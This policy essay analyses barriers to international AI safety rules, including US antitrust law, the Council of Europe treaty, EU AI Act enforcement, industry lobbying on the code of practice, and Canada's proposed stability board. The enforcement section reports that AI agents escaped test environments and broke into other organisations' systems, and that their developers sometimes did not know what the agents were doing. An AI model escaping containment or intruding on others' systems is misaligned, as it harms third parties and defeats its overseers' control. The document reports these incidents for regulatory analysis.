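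The second step is the risky one under American law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as automatically illegal.

Two developers can warn each other about a new way to bypass their models' safeguards and still release their next models whenever they like. But if they agree not to release anything before June, customers have to wait, and neither company has to worry that the other will win those customers in the meantime, so a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output.

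Good intentions may not be a legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe work.

On September 18, four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They claim the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down, mainly by publicly supporting Amodei's proposal on the day he made it. The customers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

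The plaintiffs will need to show that the companies reached an agreement. Several executives welcomed the same essay, which is weak evidence of one. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling doesn't show that the claims are sound.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start working to build public confidence in their safety. Both may be right, because companies can share much safety information without a waiver, but a joint limit on computing power would be much harder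 to defend.

Enforcement officials were wary of an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use it to keep out competitors, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on September 17 that his department was considering new guidance and would meet any developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had yet asked. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October 7 companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

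Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought guidance would be easier to change than a statute as the technology developed.

The agencies could follow the model of a 2014 statement, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Judges may find such a statement persuasive, but it doesn't stop private lawsuits. The September plaintiffs could have sued anyway, and antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. That risk is the best argument for Congress to pass an exemption. A Senate bill from July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), includes one, but its definition of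 unauthorised access covers the theft and copying of models, which has little to do with slowing their development.

The uncertainty probably also discourages some lawful cooperation. An article in Just Security reports that employees of AI developers often cite their lawyers' caution as a central reason the companies don't work together more on security.

Antitrust law wouldn't prevent Congress from ordering every developer to wait 45 days, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other. They may also lobby together for such a law, a right that the Supreme Court recognised in 1961. Antitrust is therefore mainly an obstacle to agreements the companies might make in place of legislation.

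### Why Europe and China face different limits

The European Union already has a binding AI law, so its negotiators have less to offer. The European Commission can't trade away part of the AI Act at a summit, because only the European Parliament and the member governments can amend it. The Act contains no 45-day access period, so the EU would have to change its law to adopt the imagined rule. The original Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

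Europe's political argument over the AI Act has continued since it became law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. The proposal would not change when the main duties for frontier models start, but it gave other governments a reason to wait before copying the Act.

China can move much faster. In 2023 its internet regulator went from draft to final rules for public generative AI services in about three months. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Adding 45 days of government access would be a fairly small change.

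Those same rules require content to reflect "core socialist values", so China's pre-release review covers political speech as well as safety. Democratic governments couldn't adopt the same review. China could agree to a separate test for risks such as a model helping with biological weapons, but a foreign government would struggle to confirm that officials applied it to a favoured company.

### Military secrets and trade secrets

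Governments usually exempt their own security work from the rules they write. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security. If the 45-day rule had the same exception, a developer could supply a hacking model to an intelligence agency without any outside test. Each government might also suspect its rivals of exempting their most dangerous systems.

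Trade secrets also limit what governments can share with each other. Testers may need to see how a developer trained a model or got round its safeguards, which competitors would pay a great deal to know. A US official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, so American testers couldn't simply send their findings to London or Tokyo.

Congress could solve much of this by naming the foreign institutes that may see the results and requiring them to keep the results confidential. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe a company compensation for revealing secrets it had promised to protect, but not if the company had handed over the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure.

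### What could a determined government change?

| Obstacle | Could a determined government remove it? |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds vote for a treaty | It could avoid the vote with an executive agreement and a statute |
| 60 votes to end a Senate debate | Yes; a Senate majority could change the practice, though it would lose the same protection when in opposition |
| Dispute over state laws | Yes; Congress could choose a ceiling or a floor, or leave the matter out |
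| Antitrust risk | Yes, by statute; guidance would help but wouldn't stop private lawsuits |
| Trade secrets | Mostly, with clear rules on who may see what |
| National-security exceptions | In theory, but few governments would want to |
| A later government changes its mind | No, though a statute is harder to reverse than an executive agreement |

The Trump administration showed how quickly it can act when it used export controls against Anthropic in June. Officials could perhaps use the same powers to make developers submit to testing before they serve foreign customers, though the courts might reject that requirement and a later president could drop it. The administration hasn't publicly proposed any general testing requirement.

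Trump said on the day of the White House lunch that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Asked about cooperation with China, he said he hadn't wanted to do anything because the United States was leading.

The law still affects how much a willing president can achieve. Foreign governments know that an American executive agreement may last only until the next election, so they have less reason to make difficult changes at home in return. And because a safety bill needs support from both parties, a few opponents can demand concessions that a simple majority wouldn't have to make.

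Congress can still act when both parties want the same thing. Johnson and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, both support using this year's defence bill to add restrictions on chip exports to China, according to Lau and colleagues. A 45-day rule limiting when American companies can sell has no comparable support from the leaders of both parties.

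## Does company participation make shared rules more or less likely?

Developers have had lunch with heads of government, briefed intelligence agencies and commented on drafts, yet there are still few shared rules. One explanation is that the companies prefer having few shared rules. Another is that officials don't understand the technology well enough, and would write better rules with more help from the people who build it.

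Company influence seems to weaken rules that governments are already writing. It explains much less of why governments so seldom start.

### What each side would predict

| Claim | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Only developers know what their models can do | Companies give officials facts that nobody else could supply |
| Rules that companies help to write are workable | Companies that took part accept the result |
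| One rulebook is cheaper than many | Companies push for common rules, even fairly strict ones |
| Several companies have asked for regulation | They also support particular laws |
| Companies choose what to disclose | They add little evidence to the public record |
| Companies favour rules that suit them | Drafts move towards what companies asked for |
| Companies trade access for influence | The best-connected companies win changes that others can't |
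| Companies crowd out everyone else | Critics get fewer meetings and seats |

The first four claims favour participation and the last four count against it. Several could be true at once, since a company can supply facts that nobody else has while leaving out awkward ones.

### What companies tell officials

The claim about knowledge is the strongest of the eight. The US government learned about the weaknesses in internet cryptography from OpenAI and Anthropic. But this is mainly a reason to require AI companies to hand over information, as drug companies already must, whether or not they help write the rules.

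Public consultations are one way to check the information companies volunteer. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to identify the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, civil society groups and universities each cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

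These results challenge both supporters and critics of company participation. Companies don't seem to enrich the public record more than anyone else. They also don't seem to overwhelm officials with technical material that only companies can produce, which is one way critics expect them to gain control. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies that kind of power.

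The study can't settle the question, because its "business" category covers every kind of firm that commented, and because counting citations misses what developers report about their own unpublished tests, which is the information officials most lack. Companies can also make their case through lobbyists, the press and testimony to Congress.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines these less visible channels through 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. In 15 of the interviews, the experts described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider at all. They described direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control over what information officials see in nine.

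Most of the experts nevertheless didn't think companies had "captured" American AI policy, in the sense that their influence had produced policies against the public interest. The majority worried about weak rules or none, whereas in the classic version of capture, large companies welcome strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises a more general worry that lawmakers rushing to protect the public will expose it to capture by the companies whose expertise they need.

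The seventeen opinions help show where influence might occur, but they don't measure it, and none of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 articles published around the final EU AI Act negotiations and the first three AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The count depends on what journalists chose to cover, though, and the arguments they reported may not have changed any rules.

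### Lobbying over Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Japan Today's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports an analysis of the European Union's register of lobbyists by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The big technology companies declare €73 million a year in EU lobbying, including more than €10 million from Meta. According to La Notizia's *Lobby Ue, un 2026 da record* (2026), the sector's spending has risen by 58% since 2020. Business representatives had 40% of the meetings held by European commissioners' private offices in 2025, compared with 16% for non-governmental organisations.

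Three American companies, Google, Apple and Amazon, also each have more meetings with EU officials than any European company, according to a Financial Times analysis summarised by Kitson (2026) in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*. These figures cover every subject, including privacy and competition law, and the companies report their own spending. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests.

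Yet the same group thinks two much smaller European companies swayed the final negotiations on the AI Act that December. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had access to the highest levels of their own governments, which wanted European champions and pressed for lighter duties on developers of general-purpose models. If that account is right, lobbying budgets are a poor guide to influence, because a government that wants its own frontier developer may need little persuading.

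The negotiators left many details to the code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that they did so because general-purpose AI had entered the legislation late and the usual process for writing technical standards was too slow for the Act's timetable. The main complaint about the drafting process was then that developers had separate workshops with the drafters. The European Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. That is a sensible reason to consult them, but not to keep other people from knowing what they said.

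*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based on interviews and leaked lobby papers, describes how the arrangement worked. American companies made up nearly half of the developers on the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations couldn't attend, and sources said these organisations never received the minutes officials had promised. In plenary meetings they typed questions into an app and voted on which ones officials should answer. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft. Even so, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers.

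The leaked papers make it possible to compare what companies wanted with what the drafters did:

- In the second draft, developers had to check for the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, to make this check optional. The drafters did so in the third draft.
- The second draft called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets bought from others. Google and Microsoft objected to the copyright measures, and the third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

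The final code lists four risks, not including discrimination, that developers of the most capable models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The sequence fits the claim that drafts move towards what companies ask for, but it doesn't prove that their request caused the change. The identical wording suggests that two competitors coordinated. The Commission was already trying to look friendly to business, and a drafter might have decided on their own that discrimination is easier to test for in a hiring tool than in a general-purpose model. The companies also didn't get everything. After the code came out, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei said that developers had won important concessions but that provisions on rights and copyright had survived, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI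 code of practice*.

Companies could refuse to sign the EU's AI code of practice, which gave them a form of leverage that campaigners lacked. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue that some officials had come to judge the code's success by whether big companies signed it. They also write that leading American companies saw a late version of the text that others had not seen. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati wanted a strict code, but their main legal point is sound. The AI Act also applies to companies that don't sign the code, so the Commission could have adopted a tougher one without their signatures.

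Consulted companies did not always agree to the rules. Meta was on the workshop list and still refused to sign. Four other leading developers signed in full, which somewhat supports the claim that companies accept rules they help to write, though companies also find a rule easier to accept after they have weakened it.

Despite this lobbying, 27 countries share a binding law on frontier models. The companies probably weakened its requirements in practice, but they didn't stop it from passing.

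### One rulebook, but which one?

Executives often say they would prefer one set of rules to many. Whether that preference helps governments agree depends on how many rules their companies already face.

A company can sincerely want one rulebook and still oppose the one on offer. As a made-up example, suppose eight countries each require their own test, and each test costs a developer $2 million, for a total of $16 million. The developer would save money by supporting a single common test that cost $10 million. But if only two of the countries required a test, the developer would pay $4 million, and the common test would cost it $6 million more. In either case, the developer would do best with a common test that cost $1 million.

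Few governments have binding rules for frontier models, so the present situation is closer to the second case. A comparison of what four American developers say and do is fairly consistent with this.

| Developer | What it asked for or welcomed in public in 2026 | What it has done about actual laws and rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An international forum to set testing standards | Signed the EU code; opposed making government previews of models a permanent practice |
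| Google | A standards body led by the United States | Signed the EU code after lobbying to narrow it; belongs to a trade group that wants one national rulebook instead of many state laws |
| Anthropic | A slowdown, outside evaluators and a fair legal process for blocking unsafe models | Signed the EU code; endorsed California's frontier AI law before it passed; sought a narrow antitrust waiver |
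| Meta | Nothing comparable, though Zuckerberg called the September accord "a start" | Refused to sign the EU code |

It would be unfair to call all of this hypocrisy. Google can want common tests for severe risks and still think a safety code is the wrong place to deal with discrimination, and OpenAI can want published standards but dislike a secret preview. Anthropic has backed a law that binds it, and Meta has been fairly open about opposing such rules. But companies mostly ask for international bodies that don't exist yet, which requires very little of them, and lobby against requirements that might apply to them next year.

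AI companies have had some success with their domestic requests. When Trump's executive order gave the government 30 days with a new model instead of the 90 in an earlier draft, Politico called it the industry's latest victory against federal oversight, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The companies have had less success internationally, where the forum that executives proposed at Évian doesn't exist. The version that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis supported would have excluded China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), so it would not have covered three of the nine leading developers.

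Executives also ask governments for several things at once. At the G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, Sam Altman told ministers that worry about AI was justified, and compared safety rules to the fire codes that cities adopted after great fires. He also said that using AI was not optional, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia urged every country to build the infrastructure for it, according to Noovo Info's *Les patrons américains de l’IA défendent une technologie incontournable au G20* (2026). The ministers' text covers adoption at length but doesn't mention testing frontier models. Britain's science minister, Chris McDonald, said that people who run companies don't have the same responsibilities as people who run countries.

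### The AI for Good Global Commission

In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, launched a commission in which companies hold most of the seats. Its co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. The list in ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General Launch AI for Good* has 44 founding members:

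| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies | 27 |
| National governments | 8 |
| International organisations | 6 |
| Non-profit organisations | 2 |
| Trade associations | 1 |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have seats, but OpenAI, Meta and xAI don't. The only Chinese company is ZTE, which makes telecoms equipment, and nobody represents a university.

More than 45 civil society organisations, academics and other experts objected in the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), published by ECNL, a European non-profit law centre. They pointed out that the ITU had spent two decades promoting internet governance that includes campaigners, academics and engineers as well as governments and companies. They asked for independent seats on the commission, a regular way to contribute to its work, and an explanation of how the commission relates to the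 UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people hear most quickly from the people AI affects.

The complaint about representation is justified, but the commission is a weak example of companies blocking rules because it has no power to make them. ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* describes a body that will look for "practical pathways" to trust, innovation and human capability. The American and Chinese governments aren't members, so it couldn't bring about a rule for most frontier developers even if every executive on it wanted one.

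The effect of company participation on the agenda could matter more. The overview covers skills, data, the concentration of computing power and AI's influence on young people, but doesn't mention testing frontier models before release. If a president spends a day discussing the subjects it covers with 27 executives, that leaves less time for others, such as testing.

Including civil society wouldn't by itself have produced firmer results. The signatories praised the UN's Global Dialogue, held in Geneva the same week, for its efforts to include them, but it still ended in general statements.

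### Why the chemical industry changed its mind

The best-known case of an industry helping governments agree on a strict international rule is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the layer. For about a decade, the American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, and other manufacturers argued that the evidence was too uncertain to justify new limits.

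In September 1986 the American CFC industry's main lobby group said it would accept an international limit on the growth of production, and DuPont also supported international limits. A year later, governments agreed to halve consumption by the end of the 1990s, which went well beyond what the industry had proposed. In March 1988 DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed on a full phase-out.

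Self-interest could explain why DuPont changed its position. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency, which then had a deadline for deciding on new CFC rules. American producers feared strict rules at home while European competitors faced none. DuPont also thought it could develop substitutes within about five years, but they would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* that some Europeans suspected DuPont already had substitutes ready. Chinese officials have similar suspicions about American motives on AI safety.

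| What helped in the case of CFCs | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Producers expected national rules if there was no treaty | Partly; the EU and two American states have laws, but Congress doesn't look close to passing one |
| Companies could sell a substitute | Mostly not; a developer that can't release its best model has only weaker ones to sell |
| CFCs were about 2% of DuPont's sales | No; companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic live off their frontier models |
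| Governments could count tonnes produced and traded | Only for chips and data centres, not for what a model can do |
| The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out | Not yet; the US restricts chip sales to China, but no agreement offers access in return for joining |
| Scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer | Partly; AI-assisted hacking is real, but the worst predicted harms haven't happened |

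The lack of a substitute is the hardest problem. Nemitz and Oueslati think safer, better-tested models would sell more widely in Europe, where doubts about reliability hold back adoption. If so, a strict rule could create a market for them, as the CFC limits did for substitute chemicals, but no developer has yet risked its business on that.

Governments can change the first condition themselves. As more of them pass their own laws on frontier models, a developer saves more by supporting shared rules. The ozone case also suggests that excluding campaigners has a practical drawback, since one of their lawsuits helped create the threat of regulation that made industry cooperative.

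### Talks that fail without the companies

Governments do no better at agreeing on shared rules when they meet without companies, which suggests that companies are not the main obstacle. Diplomats weakened the UN's 2025 resolution on AI in negotiations among themselves, and news reports don't mention any executives in the talks that produced Trump and Xi's vague understanding at Shenzhen.

A critic can answer that companies lobby their own governments before international talks begin. This is a good objection in the American case. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that companies complained the EU code was excessive, and that the US government's mission in Brussels then sent the Commission a letter opposing it. But the Trump administration has its own reasons to oppose such rules, above all its race with China, so it's hard to tell whether the companies persuaded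 it.

The objection that corporate lobbying blocks shared rules is weaker outside the United States. China's government can regulate its AI companies quickly, and most UN members have no frontier developer to lobby them. Even without corporate lobbying, Washington and Beijing would be unable to check each other's models, and most other governments would still care more about access. If governments overcame those obstacles, company influence would probably matter more than it does now, because governments would be drafting requirements that developers had reason to resist.

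## Where do common AI rules exist, and could a standing body extend them?

In a few cases, governments have agreed on common AI rules or something close to them. The Council of Europe has a treaty and the European Union has a law. The G7 has a code of conduct with a reporting scheme, a network of government institutes runs joint tests, and ten countries signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026. Of these, only the EU's law currently puts legal duties on frontier developers.

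Canada wants a permanent international board to extend common AI rules. Existing agreements give some idea of its chances of success, because they show what governments have been willing to accept and what made accepting it easy.

### A treaty still waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It describes the convention as the first binding international treaty on AI.

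The treaty published by the Council of Europe (2024) places nearly all its duties on governments. Each government that joins must have measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, protect privacy and let people complain about harmful decisions. It must also assess whether to ban some uses. Under the provision closest to pre-release testing, governments must require tests before a system's first use "where appropriate".

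A government has to apply the convention to its own use of AI. For companies, it can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles when it signed, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. All three could comply with the convention and still require quite different things of OpenAI, so for companies the convention is closer to a shared aim than a shared rule.

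The convention also has large exemptions. National defence is outside its scope, and a government need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption, and adds that the official explanatory report extends it to security work by any type of entity, which would include companies. The exemption is slightly narrower than that, because exempted work must still respect international law, but the convention gives no outside body the power to check whether it does.

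A third exemption matters more for frontier developers. The convention doesn't cover research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. Most unreleased models would fall outside it, but it might cover a test in which AI agents broke into a hospital's patient records.

Governments that join must report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done, first within two years and then periodically. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it can't fine anyone.

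None of the treaty's rules apply yet. Twenty-one governments have signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, with Albania the most recent in June 2026. A signature shows that a government intends to join, and ratification makes the treaty binding on it. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded that ratification on May 15.

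The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, according to the legal study *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Four more governments have to ratify. The EU isn't a member state, so at least three of the four must come from the 15 member states that have signed. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and ratification would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

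### The one law in force

The EU's AI Act applies directly to companies, on the same terms in 27 countries. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, explaining how it works. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of the most advanced models must also tell the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, have outside experts test the model, and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control among the risks the Commission has in mind.

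These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office still prefers "technical compliance dialogues," in which officials and company staff discuss how to improve the company's safeguards. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, if talking fails, the office can demand information or access to a model, order safeguards, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with annual sales of $20 billion.

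The first four months of enforcement are the best available evidence of how much a regulator with legal powers can find out. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models on the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Publishing the summary is one of the Act's simpler requirements, and it had applied for a year.

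On November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

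That last remark points to a problem for any regulator, national or international, because even an inspector with a legal right to see all of a company's documents can't find a record the company never made.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies this month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said publicly only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A case could be difficult, since the Act exempts research activities and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument succeeds, the Act will cover more internal research than the Council of Europe's treaty does.

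The EU AI Office may not have enough staff to supervise general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the group Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months have now passed without a formal investigation.

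### Agreements without penalties

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Its recommendations include looking for risks before release and publishing what models can and can't do. Since February 2025, developers have been able to report how they follow the code by answering a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers.

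Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, and the number had risen to 31 by October 2026, when a revised version of the scheme came out. 春夏冬 notes that seven were Japanese both times, so all the growth came from other countries. A separate group of 69 countries and the EU supports the process in general terms, making it one of the more widely endorsed efforts on AI.

The G7's common questionnaire is useful because it lets readers compare developers' answers, but the G7 has not agreed on what a good answer would be. Developers write their own answers and face no penalty for a poor one, or for not answering.

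The network of AI security institutes has come closer to a common technical standard. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In a 2025 exercise, several institutes ran the same safety tests on two open-weight models in ten languages. They found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the automated scoring. A later exercise tested AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Exercises like these are necessary because two governments can't accept each other's results until they know that a difference in scores comes from the model and not from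 how they ran the test.

The institutes used open-weight models, so they didn't need a company's permission. They usually would need it for the closed and often unreleased models that worry governments most. No government has to adopt the network's methods, and no developer has to pass its tests.

The newest agreement, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, covers AI supply chains. The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed it on November 15, 2026. According to VOA, they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that the supply chains rely on. Anews reports that they will also set up working groups on subjects including security and AI adoption. An American official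 expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

The declaration is part of Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan as members, but not Canada or Mexico, and reports that critics call the group unfocused, non-binding and centred on the United States. Those criticisms also apply to the declaration, which has no provisions specific to AI developers and sets no penalty for signatories that do little about smuggling. It could still lead to firmer rules because the signatories already have customs officers and export laws, while most governments have less in place for testing models.

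| Agreement | Who has to act | What happens if they don't | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Governments, which choose how to deal with companies | Questions from other governments | 21 signatures, one ratification on the latest list; not in force |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that supply models in the EU | Fines, or withdrawal of the model | In force; enforceable since August |
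| Hiroshima code and reporting scheme | Developers that volunteer | Nothing | 31 organisations reporting |
| Joint testing by the institutes' network | The institutes themselves | Nothing | Operating, with no power over developers |
| San Francisco Declaration | The governments that signed | No set penalty | Signed in November; working groups planned |

### What made agreement possible?

Governments agree more easily when they are few or think alike. The G7 and the institutes' network are small, and the San Francisco signatories all work closely with Washington. But 27 countries agreed on the AI Act, and the way the EU makes laws better explains the Act's firm duties. Most EU laws need a large majority of governments and the approval of the European Parliament, so a single government couldn't have blocked the Act. At the UN or the G20, one government's objection might have reduced those duties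 to aims.

An existing institution also has practical advantages. The Council of Europe already had lawyers, a secretariat and decades of experience with human rights treaties. The OECD could publish the Hiroshima reports without a dispute over where to put a new office. 春夏冬 points out that Japan gains when the G7 builds on existing work, because Japan can bring along the scheme it started, whereas a new institution would start a contest over design and leadership. Still, the institutes' network and Pax Silica were both new, so governments can do without an existing institution when they want to.

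The joint tests and the supply-chain declaration were easier to agree on because each had a narrow subject. Narrowness can't explain the agreement on the AI Act, which covers products as different as chatbots and medical devices.

The explanation that fits these cases best is that common rules exist where they place little burden on the strongest state. The United States could sign the Council of Europe's treaty because signing didn't yet oblige it to do anything, and the treaty left it free to decide how to treat its companies. The Hiroshima code is voluntary. The San Francisco Declaration mostly puts the burden on smugglers and on China, which wasn't there. The AI Act is the exception. It could cost American companies a great deal, but the United States had no vote on it, so the explanation seems to apply only to the burden on governments that are able to say no.

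This is discouraging for a new body. If it needs American consent, the United States will probably agree only to rules that impose little burden on it. If it proceeds without that consent, it will need some other leverage over American companies.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

Mark Carney's model for a new body is the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. He chaired it from 2011 to 2018. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from the G20 economies and several other financial centres, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The United States and China both belong.

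The board works by consensus, and its standards have no legal force until its members write them into national law. For example, in 2015 the board agreed on how much the world's largest banks should set aside to cover losses, so that a failing bank wouldn't need a government rescue. The standard eventually rose to 18% of a bank's risk-adjusted assets. National regulators wrote their own rules to match, some of them stricter, and are responsible for enforcing them.

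The board uses peer review to hold members to standards. Officials from several countries examine how another member, or the whole membership, has carried out a standard, and the board publishes the findings. A bad review doesn't lead to a fine, but it can embarrass a government and make foreign regulators and investors wary of its banking system.

Suppose an AI board worked the same way and agreed on a set of hacking tests that every frontier model should pass before release. Japan and Canada might write the tests into law within two years. Reviewers would then report publicly that both countries had done so and the United States hadn't, but this might not concern US officials.

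The comparison also has a serious weakness. Governments had bank inspectors with legal powers long before they created the Financial Stability Board, so the board had national regulators to coordinate. In AI, the EU's AI Office and China's regulators have legal powers, but CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute mostly test what companies agree to show them. A board of bodies like these could agree on a good standard that few of its members could enforce.

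### How Carney's idea became a Canadian proposal

Carney had reportedly raised the comparison at Évian, and in mid-September he told Bloomberg that the world needed a "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

His AI minister, Evan Solomon, took the idea to other governments. On September 18 he convened a meeting with G20 ministers on safety, and on September 22 he discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 ministers. According to Narcity, he said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do.

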